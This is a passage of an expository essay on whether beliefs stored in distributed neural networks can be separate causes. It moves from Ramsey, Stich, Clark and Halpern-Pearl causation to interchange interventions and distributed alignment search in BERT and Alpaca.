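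The sickle-cell gene is a poor analogy for beliefs in shared weights, because a gene occupies its own stretch of DNA and biochemists can say exactly how the sickle-cell version differs from the normal one. Separate things at a higher level still need not be separate at a lower one, but something at the lower level has to differ when the higher-level facts differ. If Alice's belief about e-mail was active last Monday and idle this Monday, something in her must have been different on the two days. Egan grants that folk psychology is committed to beliefs being separate causes, so she needs to say what that difference could be. She suggests that the current pattern of activation may account for the beliefs active on a particular occasion.

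Other philosophers have replied that common sense requires less than Ramsey and colleagues suppose. Ramsey's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Eliminative Materialism*, attributes this reply to Daniel Dennett and John Heil, among others. The reply is easiest to defend for general statements such as "Alice believes that her assistant works on Mondays", which might be true simply because of what she tends to say and do. It is harder to defend for the claim that she went to the office today because of this belief and not the one about e-mail.

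### A counterexample and Ramsey's answer

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, set out to refute Ramsey and colleagues with an actual network. They interpret the argument more precisely than Egan does. On their reading, if the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, then so are all the other representations they encode. The question of which representation was active therefore has an answer, which is always "all of them". This differs from the view that the question makes no sense, but neither view allows the common-sense possibility that Alice's wish to send e-mail played no part in her trip.

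Forster and Saidel say that their network is a clear and concrete counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though that representation is distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their reply more generally, as the suggestion that sophisticated analysis can identify which pieces of stored information are causally relevant. Forster and Saidel conclude that folk psychology and connectionism are complementary theories that will develop together where they overlap.

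Ramsey replied that their network does not refute the 1990 argument. His main criticism was that none of the network's features are both causally discrete and truly distributed.

Network A shows how a feature can be discrete without being truly distributed. "Fish have eggs" switches on the ninth input unit, which is off in all sixteen of the sentences in Network A's training set. We can therefore add this sentence without further training by resetting only the four weights leading from the ninth unit, so that each hidden unit receives the same total for "Fish have eggs" as for "Fish have scales". The output is then above 0.9, as it is for "Fish have scales". The answers to the original sixteen sentences do not change, because the ninth unit is off for all of them. If we restore the four weights, the network loses only the added sentence.

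So one can add an item to a network like Network A and remove it again, just as Henry forgot about his keys. But these four weights belong to that item alone, so the item is not distributed over the weights that the other sentences use. Ramsey and colleagues could reply that the item has its own place, like a node in a semantic network. The example also depends on the code for eggs using a unit that no other feature uses.

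In the three-unit network from the beginning, two beliefs share the same weights. Both weights ended at 0.6, so the e-mail question, with inputs of 1 and 0.5, gets the answer 0.9. To find out how much the belief about the assistant contributed to this answer, we have to divide each weight between the two beliefs, and we can do this in several ways that all add up to the same weights.

| How we divide the weights | Share of the e-mail belief | Share of the assistant belief | What each contributes to the e-mail answer |
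|---|---|---|---|
| What each question added during training | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.40 |
| What the e-mail question needs alone, then the rest | 0.72 and 0.36 | −0.12 and 0.24 | 0.90 and 0 |
| What the assistant question needs alone, then the rest | 0.24 and −0.12 | 0.36 and 0.72 | 0.18 and 0.72 |

The belief about the assistant supplies almost half of the e-mail answer in the first row, none of it in the second, and most of it in the third. The weights, the answer, and everything else the network will ever do are the same in all three rows.

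The second row seems to be what a critic of Ramsey and colleagues is looking for. The share of the assistant belief is spread over both weights, yet it is idle when the network answers the e-mail question and active when it answers the assistant question, so it is both distributed and discrete. But we could have chosen another division, and nothing in the present network favours this one.

The first row follows what happened in training, but a network's history cannot determine which belief is at work in it now. Another network could have reached the same two weights by a different history, or a programmer could have typed them in, and all these networks would now do exactly the same things for the same reasons. Someone who wants to show that a distributed belief was active needs some other reason for dividing the weights one way rather than another.

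### A code that nobody has noticed

Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that their networks might store sentences separately in a way that is not obvious. A word processor may scatter the parts of one sentence over many memory addresses, and someone who examined those addresses would find it hard to say where the sentence was. Yet the computer stores each sentence in a functionally discrete way, because anyone who understood the system well enough could erase it without affecting the others. Networks A and B might likewise store each sentence discretely, in a code that we cannot see by looking at their weights.

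They conceded that they had no argument that came close to showing a hidden code to be impossible, and that discovering one would "seriously undermine" their position. But they thought the burden was on the critic to show that a hidden code was likely and not merely possible. They replied separately to the suggestions that the beliefs might be in the patterns of activation or in the network's dispositions to produce those patterns.

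It is reasonable to ask for more than a bare possibility, but Ramsey and colleagues also need to show that the networks they built are of the kind their argument describes, which they define as networks in which the representation of particular propositions cannot be isolated. The scattered weights of Network A show that isolating one is difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible, and neither do the scattered addresses in the word processor.

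If someone found a hidden code in Network A, the conditional would still be true, because Network A would no longer be one of the networks it covers. The conditional also wouldn't apply to Alice if her memory turned out to contain such a code. We therefore have to examine a particular network to find out whether the conditional applies to it.

In 2007 Ramsey argued that the 1990 paper had not gone far enough, because networks of this kind have no inner representations at all. On this view, Alice's memory would contain nothing that stood for the assistant or the e-mail, so it could not contain a hidden code for her beliefs.

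## Can counterfactuals pick out the belief that was active?

In *Radical Ascent* (1991), the philosopher Andy Clark proposed that we don't need a hidden code to tell which belief caused an action. He accepted that a network might mix all its beliefs together in the same weights, but thought we could still identify the cause by asking what the agent would have done without that belief. Stich criticised the proposal in his half of the same symposium.

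Stich and Clark both cared about the principle of individual efficacy, that there is typically a definite answer to whether a particular belief played a part. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich treats it as a consequence of propositional modularity, since beliefs that can be active or idle separately must each be one or the other on any given occasion. Clark accepted the principle but rejected propositional modularity, so he had to explain how one belief could be a cause when another was not, even if no separate part of the agent corresponded to either.

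On Clark's account, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have performed the action without the belief. Suppose a woman sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. If she had not believed there had been a crash, she would not have dialled, so this belief caused her to dial. She also believes that cats have fur, but she would have dialled without that belief, so it was not a cause. Both conclusions agree with common sense, and we can reach them without looking inside her head.

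Clark restricted the test to agents who qualify as believers on other grounds. They must grasp the concepts we use to describe their beliefs and have a conscious mental life. He called this two-stage position "dog-legged realism". We first establish that someone is the kind of being that has beliefs, and then use counterfactuals to work out which of her beliefs caused what.

In a later paper, *Dealing in Futures*, Clark explains why he did not expect to find a separate inner item for each belief. We use sentences to describe protein folding, geology and cooking, he points out, without concluding that any of these involve inner items resembling sentences. When we say that Pepa believes the sun will shine, we are describing the whole range of things she can and would do. Perhaps only Pepa herself carries the belief, rather than some part of her brain.

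### What would a network be like without one belief?

To apply Clark's test to a network with distributed storage, we need to know what the network would have been like without the belief we are testing. In the three-unit network described earlier, both weights settled at 0.6 and the network answered 0.9 to both questions. Suppose we want to know whether the belief about the assistant helped cause the "yes" to the e-mail question. This is difficult because we can imagine the network without that belief in several ways.

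| How we imagine the network without the belief | Weights | Assistant answer | E-mail answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| We never train it on the assistant question | 0.72 and 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| We subtract what the assistant question added | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| We make the smallest change that ends the "yes" about the assistant | 0.44 and 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| We reset both weights so that the e-mail answer stays the same | 1.00 and −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

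An output must be above 0.5 to count as "yes", so the untrained network in the first row still answers "yes" about the assistant and has the belief. The networks in the other three rows lack it. Subtracting what the assistant question added also removes the "yes" to the e-mail question, so the belief about the assistant passes Clark's test as a cause of that answer. If we instead make the smallest change to the weights that removes the belief, measured by the sum of the squared changes, the e-mail answer stays just above 0.5 and the belief fails the test. It also fails if we reset both weights together.

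Clark reasonably replies that when we ask what Alice would have done if she had not believed that her assistant was in, we imagine her other beliefs staying the same. The last row of the table is the closest match to this, so the belief about the assistant did not cause the e-mail answer. The test then has a definite meaning whenever some change to the weights removes one belief without changing the others. Stich's objection applies even to an agent whose beliefs we can remove one at a time.

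### Inspector Clouseau and the butler

Stich used an example from the 1990 paper in which a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season, and he also believes that the morning train is not running. Either belief, together with common background knowledge, is enough to show that the butler is lying, and Clouseau concludes that he is.

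According to Stich, common sense allows that Clouseau may have relied only on his belief about the train, only on his belief about the hotel, or on both. Suppose he relied on the belief about the train because it was more prominent in his mind, and his long-held belief about the hotel played no part. Without the belief about the train, he might not have reached his conclusion, but he might well have remembered the hotel and reached it anyway. In that case, the counterfactual "without the belief about the train, he would not have reached the conclusion" is false, even though that belief led him to it.

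Under Clark's test, neither belief then counts as a cause, since Clouseau would also have reached the conclusion without the belief about the hotel. Ramsey and colleagues had already allowed that Alice's idle wish to send e-mail might similarly have led her to act if the reason she acted on had been absent.

Stich calls Clouseau's conclusion "over-determined", meaning that if one belief doesn't cause it, another will. In the terms used here this is pre-emption, not overdetermination, because only one of the beliefs operates. He also argues that the example is ordinary, because people often have several quite different beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion, or several pairs of beliefs and desires that would lead them to the same action. Some trained networks similarly contain backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual ones.

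Clark might say that without the belief about the train, Clouseau would have reached his conclusion a few seconds later or in a slightly different frame of mind, so it would have been a different event. The test would then count that belief as a cause, but it would count too many other things as well. If a small change in timing is enough, then the coffee that made Clouseau think faster is also a cause of his concluding that the butler lied. So is the belief about the hotel, if holding it in reserve slowed him down at all.

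By 1991 Stich had come to doubt that any discovery about common-sense psychology would help to show that there are no beliefs. That doubt does not affect his objection to Clark, which concerns only what it takes for one belief and not another to be a cause. The objection also does not depend on distributed storage. Clark's test would give the same wrong answer about a detective who kept each belief on a separate index card, and it also gives the wrong answer about Suzy's rock. This suggests that the problem is the simple counterfactual, and that a better one might succeed.

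### Halpern and Pearl's definition

In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of an *actual cause*, meaning what caused a particular event. "David's smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about an actual cause, while "smoking causes cancer" is a claim about causes in general. They revised the definition in 2005 to deal with a counterexample. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) revised it again and made it simpler.

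The definition applies to a *causal model*, which consists of variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and a list of those values is called a *context*. The equations determine the other variables. The three rules about Suzy, Billy and the bottle form such a model. We intervene on a variable by replacing its equation with a value we choose.

Let M be a model, u a context, and φ a statement about the variables, such as "the bottle shatters". The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means φ is true in that model and context, and ¬φ means φ is false. Square brackets mark an intervention, so [X ← 0] φ means φ would be true if we set X to 0. X can be one variable or several. X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if it meets three conditions.

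1. Both the cause and the effect happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
2. There is a set of variables W, whose actual values are w, and some other value x′ for X, such that φ would be false if we set X to x′ and held W at w: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition amounts to Clark's test, which lawyers call the *but-for* test, so everything that passes that test is still a cause. If W is not empty, we can hold some of what actually happened fixed while we remove the candidate cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing is not a further cause of it.

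The 2001 and 2005 versions let us set other variables to values they did not have, such as supposing that Billy never threw his rock. This made too many things causes, so those versions needed a further condition to rule out Billy's throw. The 2015 version lets us hold variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Halpern explains the change by noting that we say Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not.

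### The definition applied to Clouseau

Let T be 1 if Clouseau believes that the train is not running, and H be 1 if he believes that the hotel is closed. Let RT be 1 if he uses the belief about the train in reaching his conclusion, and RH be 1 if he uses the belief about the hotel. L is 1 if he concludes that the butler is lying. If he uses the hotel only when he has not used the train, the equations are:

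- RT = T
- RH = H and not RT
- L = RT or RH

He holds both beliefs, so T = 1 and H = 1. Therefore RT = 1, RH = 0 and L = 1.

If we set T to 0, RT becomes 0, so RH becomes 1 and L stays at 1. This is Stich's objection to Clark, written as equations. The 2015 definition also allows us to hold RH at its actual value of 0 while we set T to 0. Then RT and RH are both 0, so L is 0. The set W contains only RH, all three conditions hold, and T = 1 is an actual cause of L = 1.

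The same test shows that H = 1 is not a cause. If we set H to 0, RT is still 1, so L is still 1. Holding T, RT or RH at its actual value doesn't change this, because L is 1 whenever RT is 1. H = 1 is also not part of a joint cause with T. Setting both to 0 makes L equal to 0, but T meets the first two conditions alone, so the third condition excludes the larger set.

If the model has no variables between the beliefs and the conclusion, its only equation is L = T or H. Setting only T or only H to 0 leaves L at 1, because the other belief is still 1. Holding that other belief fixed at 1 doesn't help, since it keeps L at 1. Setting both to 0 makes L 0, so under the 2015 version the two beliefs are jointly a cause and neither is a cause by itself. Halpern calls each of them *part of a cause*. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each belief is a cause. The two beliefs therefore have the same status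 under all three versions, whereas T is a cause and H is not under all three when the model includes RT and RH.

In both models, Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying as long as Clouseau has at least one of the two beliefs. The same is true of the other two possibilities that Stich described.

| What Clouseau relied on | Equations for RT and RH | RT | RH | Actual cause of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
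| The train only | RT = T; RH = H and not RT | 1 | 0 | T |
| The hotel only | RH = H; RT = T and not RH | 0 | 1 | H |
| Both | RT = T; RH = H | 1 | 1 | T and H jointly |

If an experimenter could give Clouseau either belief and take it away again, but could observe only whether he reached the conclusion, the results would be the same in every row, even though the rows differ in the values of RT and RH. The conclusions he would reach with and without each belief are therefore not evidence of those values, though his own account of his reasoning, or the time he takes, might be evidence of them.

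Walkingshaw and Erwig (2011), in *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation*, make the same point with a program that works out causes from diagrams. A general and a major both order a private to charge, and he charges. If the diagram has only an arrow from each order to the private, the program gives either order as a sufficient cause. Walkingshaw and Erwig then add a part for the major's *effective* order, which the general's order blocks, as RT blocks RH. The program now gives the general's order as the only cause, although the private charges under the same combinations of orders as before.

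In their story, the general's rank justifies the extra part. If the general had ordered a retreat, the private would have retreated whatever the major said, so a further experiment on the private's behaviour could show which order took precedence. We can't run such an experiment on Clouseau. If he came to believe that the train was running, he would still have no reason to think that the butler had stayed at a closed hotel, and he would still conclude that the butler was lying.

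Stich's objection therefore defeats Clark's simple test but not the repaired one. The repair works against Clark's aim of identifying causes without looking for inner states that correspond to each belief, because the repaired test needs one state that stands for Clouseau's using the belief about the train and another that stands for his using the belief about the hotel. This is still less than propositional modularity requires, since T and H could share every weight in his memory as long as RT and RH were distinct states while he was thinking about the butler. Davidson's theory requires the same of Alice's two reasons.

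### Beliefs that add up

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, criticizes the 2015 definition with an example in which Jane gives Bob half of a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Bob dies, and he would have died without Jane's poison but not without Julie's. Julie's act is therefore a cause, and the definition's third condition then stops Jane's act from being even part of one. Dyrkolbotn finds this hard to accept, because Jane did poison Bob and nothing prevented her poison from working.

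Halpern discussed a similar case. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Which company counts as a cause depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

| Amount that kills the fish | If A had dumped nothing | If B had dumped nothing | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | They live | They live | A and B, each separately |
| 80 kg | They live | They die | A only |
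| 50 kg | They die | They die | A and B jointly |

If 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish, company B is neither a cause nor part of one, although it put 60 kilograms into the same river. If the fish are more sensitive and 50 kilograms is enough, company B becomes part of the cause. Halpern thinks the right answer in the 80-kilogram case is unclear. He notes that the law would typically treat B as contributing, and suggests handling such cases by adding measures of responsibility and blame to the definition.

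This matters for beliefs in a network because units add up their inputs. Suppose a unit needs a total input of at least 80 before the network concludes that the butler is lying. An activation that represents the train sends it 100, and one that represents the hotel sends it 60. By the 2015 definition, the hotel is not a cause, just as it was not when RH was 0 and the belief about the hotel contributed nothing. But that belief should count as idle only when it contributed nothing, so the definition fails to distinguish two cases that differ in whether the belief was idle.

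The verdict also depends on what else could have happened. Dyrkolbotn observes that if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, Jane's act would have been part of the cause. Similarly, suppose that the activation for the train could fall to 50 but no lower. Lowering it to 50 would leave a total of 110, and removing the hotel's 60 would leave 100, either of which is enough. Doing both would leave 50, which is not enough, so the two are now a joint cause, although what actually happened is the same.

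Under Dyrkolbotn's proposed *principle of presumption*, we should treat a possible cause as pre-empted only if something in the model shows that it was blocked. Billy's rock meets this condition because it did not hit the bottle, but Jane's poison does not, because no variable represents anything stopping it. The evidence must also come from something that is not a cause of the effect; otherwise, any two causes could each count as blocking the other. Dyrkolbotn offers the principle as a condition that a good definition should meet, not as a definition of his own.

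This seems right for the question about reasons, which is whether the belief about the hotel took part in Clouseau's inference. The belief could have taken part even if the inference did not depend on it, so an investigator who finds that H was not an actual cause should also check whether RH was 0.

The definition may also admit too many causes. Suppose that Clouseau would have thought of the hotel first, but a timetable on the wall made him think of the train instead. Let S be 1 if he sees the timetable. Then RT = S, RH = not RT, and L = RT or RH. If we hold RH at 0 and set S to 0, L becomes 0, so seeing the timetable caused him to conclude that the butler was lying. Many people would say that it affected only how he reached that conclusion. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which an engineer's switch sends a train down one of two tracks that later rejoin. He suggests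 disregarding comparisons with situations that are less normal than the actual one, such as one where the train fails to take the left-hand track when the switch points left.

This suggestion is risky for our purposes because a rule that excluded the timetable on these grounds would also exclude the belief about the train. With H fixed at 1, the equations for the timetable are the same as those that made T a cause, with S in place of T. If it is abnormal for Clouseau not to think of the hotel when he hasn't seen the timetable, it is also abnormal for him not to think of it when he has no belief about the train. It is better to accept that the timetable was a cause, as Dyrkolbotn is inclined to do for the railway switch. But it was not one of Clouseau's reasons, since a timetable on a wall does not support the conclusion that a butler is lying. Being a cause is not enough to make something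 a reason, as Davidson's climber example shows.

No definition of actual causation is generally accepted. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) derives twelve formal definitions from different ways of combining necessity and sufficiency, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best we can do is show that a definition is useful.

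### Invented variables

The more serious difficulty is that adding variables can change which belief counts as a cause. In the model where nothing comes between the beliefs and the conclusion, L = T or H. We can define a new variable B as "H and not T" and rewrite the equation as L = T or B. The new model gives the same value of L as the old one for every combination of T and H. But B is actually 0, and if we hold it at 0 and set T to 0, L becomes 0. So T is now a cause and H is not. If we had instead defined C as "T and not H" and written L = H or C, H would be a cause and T would not.

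Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either a lightning strike or an arsonist's match would have been enough to start. Without extra variables, the lightning and the match are a joint cause. With one extra variable, the lightning is the only cause. With three, which record whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, each is a cause by itself. He regards this dependence on the variables as a strength, because our choice of variables reflects what we want to know about the fire. He had already argued in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) that many supposed counterexamples to the earlier definition fit two different stories, and that extra variables distinguish them.

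That may be acceptable for forest fires, but not for Clouseau, because if there is a fact about which belief he relied on, it can't depend on which variables we find interesting. Yet B has almost the same equation as RH. The first model of Clouseau made T the only cause because it included RH, and we have just reached the same verdict through a redescription that adds nothing to what happens inside him.

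RH is supposed to be a state of Clouseau, such as the hotel's coming to mind. It would normally occur if he hadn't thought of the train, but something else could prevent it; someone might distract him at that moment, for example. B is only shorthand for "H and not T". If T is 0 and H is 1, B is 1 by definition, and nobody could hold it at 0 by interfering with Clouseau. The calculation that made T a cause in the rewritten model therefore relied on an intervention that no one could carry out.

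Dyrkolbotn raises a related objection to the ordinary analysis of Suzy and Billy. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we consider a case where she doesn't throw, Billy does, and his rock still misses. The model's equations rule this out, since Billy always hits an intact bottle. But the equations describe what happens when nobody interferes, and a bystander could catch Billy's rock. The case is therefore unusual but possible, whereas a variable that we have merely defined can't depart from its definition.

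The repaired test can tell us which belief was active only if RT and RH are states that someone could change one at a time without changing the beliefs. We can't meet this requirement by writing down a convenient model. We also can't expect to find the right states by trying every combination, because the second condition lets us hold any set of variables fixed, and Halpern proved that deciding whether even a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast for all large models.

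The three-unit network's two inputs feed directly into its output, so when it answers the e-mail question, no activation in between could stand for its using one belief and not the other. Network A has four hidden units between its inputs and its output. Such states could exist only in the activations of those units, and an experimenter would have to test whether any combination of these activations behaves like RT or RH.

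## How could interventions on activations test which belief drove an output?

Researchers look for such states by copying activations from one run of a network into another. In an *interchange intervention*, they run the network on one input, the *base*, but set some of its activations to the values they take on a second input, the *source*. If the copied activations carry a particular piece of information, the network should answer the base question as though that one piece had come from the source.

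Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this technique *activation patching* in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They generally prefer it to setting activations to zero, because zero has no special meaning in a network and tends to push the network further from its normal states. Copying activations also lets the experimenter choose what to vary. For example, if the source is "The Louvre is in" and the base is "The Colosseum is in", only the landmark differs.

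### Comparing a network with a simpler model

An experimenter who copies activations needs a prediction to compare the result with. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) takes the prediction from a simple causal model of the task. Its example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y, then add z, and we want to know whether the network does the same.

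1. Write the simple causal model. Here it has a variable S, with S = x + y, and its output is S + z.
2. Propose an *alignment map*, the rule that says which part of the network's activations corresponds to S. Call that part L.
3. Run the simple model on the base (1, 2, 3), but set S to the value it takes on the source (4, 5, 6). S is then 9, so the model predicts 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the same base, with the activations at L copied from its run on the source, and see whether it outputs 12.

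Among the wrong answers, an output of 6 would suggest that L makes no difference, 15 that it carries the total of all three numbers, and 9 that it carries only x.

Let N be the network, C the simple model, b a base and s a source. N[L ← s](b) is the network's output on b when we set L to the values it takes on s, and C[S ← s](b) is the simple model's output after the matching change to S. The experiment tests whether

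N[L ← s](b) = C[S ← s](b).

If this equation holds for every pair of inputs, and the same is true of the simple model's other variables, the simple model is a *causal abstraction* of the network under that alignment map, so matching interventions on the two have matching effects. In trained networks, the equation usually fails for some pairs. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of pairs for which it holds.

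Another way to find out what activations contain is to train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts a given piece of information from them. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with three hidden units that hold x + y, z, and x + y + z. The output depends only on the third unit. A probe would recover x + y perfectly from the first unit, yet changing that unit would never change the answer. Containing information without using it resembles having a reason without acting on it, and interventions can detect when this happens, while reading the activations cannot.

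### The 2021 experiment on inference

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that classify the logical relation between two sentences, such as the contradiction between "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The simple model compares corresponding words, then corresponding phrases such as the two subjects, and finally the whole sentences. The researchers tested each intermediate comparison separately, using a model in which it was the only variable.

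They trained two networks on the task. One started from BERT, a language network already trained on ordinary text, and answered 88.50% of the test questions correctly. The other, an older design called a BiLSTM, started from random weights and answered 46.32% correctly. For each network, they took 1,000 questions it answered correctly and swapped activations between every ordered pair, a million pairs in all.

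Since they did not expect perfect agreement, they searched for the largest subset of questions within which every swap matched the simple model. They also required the subset to include at least one *impactful* pair, one where the swap changes the simple model's answer, because otherwise a location that did nothing could pass the test. BERT had substantial subsets for almost all the intermediate comparisons, whereas the BiLSTM's were much smaller. Probes detected the comparison between the two object phrases at nearly every location the researchers examined in BERT, but only a few locations affected the answer as the simple model predicted.

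So BERT partly followed the stages of the simple model on some of the questions. But the experiment required each variable to correspond to a whole block of activations, so it would miss two variables that shared the same units, as they can in distributed storage.

### Two variables in the same two units

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They explain the idea with a small network that takes two inputs, P and Q, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. It has two hidden units, H1 and H2, whose weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, about 0.94 and 0.34.

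- H1 = 0.94 × P − 0.34 × Q
- H2 = 0.34 × P + 0.94 × Q
- Output = H1 + H2 − 1.8

An output above 0 counts as "true". The network answers all four possible questions correctly.

| P | Q | H1 | H2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The simple model has one variable for P and one for Q, and it outputs "true" if both are true. Suppose our hypothesis is that H1 corresponds to the variable for P and H2 to the variable for Q. The base is the question where only Q is true, and the source is the question where both are true. In the simple model, copying P's variable from the source makes both variables true, so the answer becomes "true". In the network, copying H1 from the source changes it from −0.34 to 0.60, while H2 stays at 0.94. The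 output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false".

This alignment map is therefore wrong, although its accuracy is high. There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source from four questions, and copying H1 gives the predicted answer in 15 of them, or 94%. But in 12 of the 16, the swap doesn't change the simple model's answer, so copying a unit with no effect on the output would score 75%. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without this baseline for the same pairs.

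The network does contain a separate variable for P, in a combination of the two units. The value of P is 0.94 × H1 + 0.34 × H2, whatever Q is. The pair (0.94, 0.34) defines a direction in the plane with coordinates H1 and H2. The value of Q is −0.34 × H1 + 0.94 × H2, and its direction is at right angles to P's.

To change P alone, we change the activations along P's direction only:

new activations = base activations + (P in the source − P in the base) × (0.94, 0.34).

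With the same base and source as before, this gives (−0.34, 0.94) + (1 − 0) × (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28), which changes both hidden units but only one variable. The output is now 0.08, so the network's answer is "true", as the simple model predicted. The network matches the simple model on all 16 pairs for P, and the corresponding swap for Q works equally well.

Geiger and colleagues describe the same operation as a rotation. We rotate the plane by 20 degrees so that its axes line up with P and Q, copy one coordinate from the source, and rotate back. The general formula for larger networks is

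new activations = R⁻¹(the part of R(base) that we keep + the part of R(source) that we copy),

where R is a rotation of the space of activations and R⁻¹ reverses it. Each variable corresponds to one or more of the rotated axes.

Geiger and colleagues chose the small network's weights themselves, so they could work out the rotation from those weights. For trained networks they introduced *distributed alignment search*, which finds the rotation iteratively. It makes a swap, compares the network's output with the simple model's prediction, adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this with further pairs. The search changes neither the network's weights nor the simple model.

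### Scattered but separate

The small network shows that information can be scattered over units and still be functionally discrete. Neither hidden unit stands for P or for Q, and each contributes to every answer, as Network A's hidden units do. Yet P and Q can be changed independently. Someone who inspected the units one by one might miss this and conclude, as Ramsey and colleagues did about their networks, that it makes no sense to ask what P in particular contributed. The rotation is an example of the kind of hidden code that they conceded they could not rule out.

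However, P and Q are inputs, not stored beliefs, and their separate variables exist only while the network processes a question. A defender of the 1990 argument can accept all this and still say that the beliefs in the weights are inseparable. The number of separate variables is also limited. Network A's four hidden units allow only four directions at right angles to each other, so its sixteen sentences couldn't each have an independent direction.

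According to *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), the existing theory could not represent simple variables that corresponded to overlapping sets of units, because its interventions replaced everything that determined a unit's value. The paper generalises the theory to allow interventions that edit part of what determines a unit's value and leave the rest working. In the small network, for example, the swap for P leaves H1 and H2 depending on Q.

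The 2023 study of distributed alignment used a task with four objects to test the search on trained networks. The answer is "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. A network with three layers, or successive rows of units, solved the task perfectly. The simple model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. In the first layer, distributed alignment search reached 100% accuracy for this model, where chance would be about 50%. The best result from a search through groups of neighbouring units was 60%.

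The study also tested whether the variable for the first pair actually recorded which objects were in it. A search within that variable's directions found none that encoded the first object's identity better than chance, so the network seems to have represented whether the two objects were equal.

A similar check on BERT gave a different result. BERT had to judge whether one sentence implied another that differed from it in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The search found a variable for the relation between the two words, with 100% accuracy, but this variable consisted almost entirely of two smaller ones, one for each word. So a state can behave exactly like a single variable in one set of swaps and still have parts. Similarly, a location that behaved like Alice's reason for seeing the assistant might contain her desire and her belief as two separate states.

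### Alpaca and the price brackets

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights, already trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. To compare four simple models, each of which would solve the task perfectly, they used a version of the search that also learns how many directions each variable needs.

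| Variables in the simple model | Best interchange-intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% |
| The midpoint between the two limits | 70% |
| The two limits, stored as one interval | 72% |

The models that check the limits fit much better than the other two. Wu and colleagues put the baseline for those two at about 60%. All four models answer every question the same way, so Alpaca's ordinary answers could not have distinguished them.

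Further tests suggest that the search found something stable in Alpaca. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, and it worked just as well with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. It also still worked when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". At one location where the model with both checks scored 83% with the learned rotation, a random rotation scored 53%. In a network with Alpaca's design but random weights, which could not do the task, the search reached up to 69%, about what always giving the most common answer would score. This fell to 0% in every transfer test.

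Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search does not show that a variable is missing. The network may represent it in a way that no rotation can separate, or the researchers may not have thought of the right simple model. Even a perfect score would show only that the simple model is one correct description, perhaps among several.

### Applications and theory since 2025

Researchers now routinely use distributed alignment search. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies it to how language models keep track of people's pronouns, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies it to grammar in several languages, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to how the language model Llama reasons about concepts that repeat in a cycle. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*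 (2025) describes a competition on finding causal variables in language models, in which the organisers scored entries by interchange interventions.

These studies often find that a variable occupies only a small part of the activation space. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the information that distinguished several groups of inputs occupied between 12 and 32 dimensions, at most 6.3% of the network's width. The same study copied activations from a source input at each layer in turn. The network's answer never followed the source in the first three layers, but at the best layer it did so in 92% to 98% of cases in the larger models. The method can therefore clearly distinguish layers where copying activations changes the answer from layers where it doesn't.

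*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) edits part of a distributed state without using the swaps themselves to train a search for that part. It starts from a hypothesis about how a network combines the items in a list into one set of activations, and uses that hypothesis to replace one item while keeping the others. In networks trained to manipulate sequences of letters, these edits had the predicted effect almost every time. This result is harder to attribute to a search, because the edits weren't adjusted to give the right answer.

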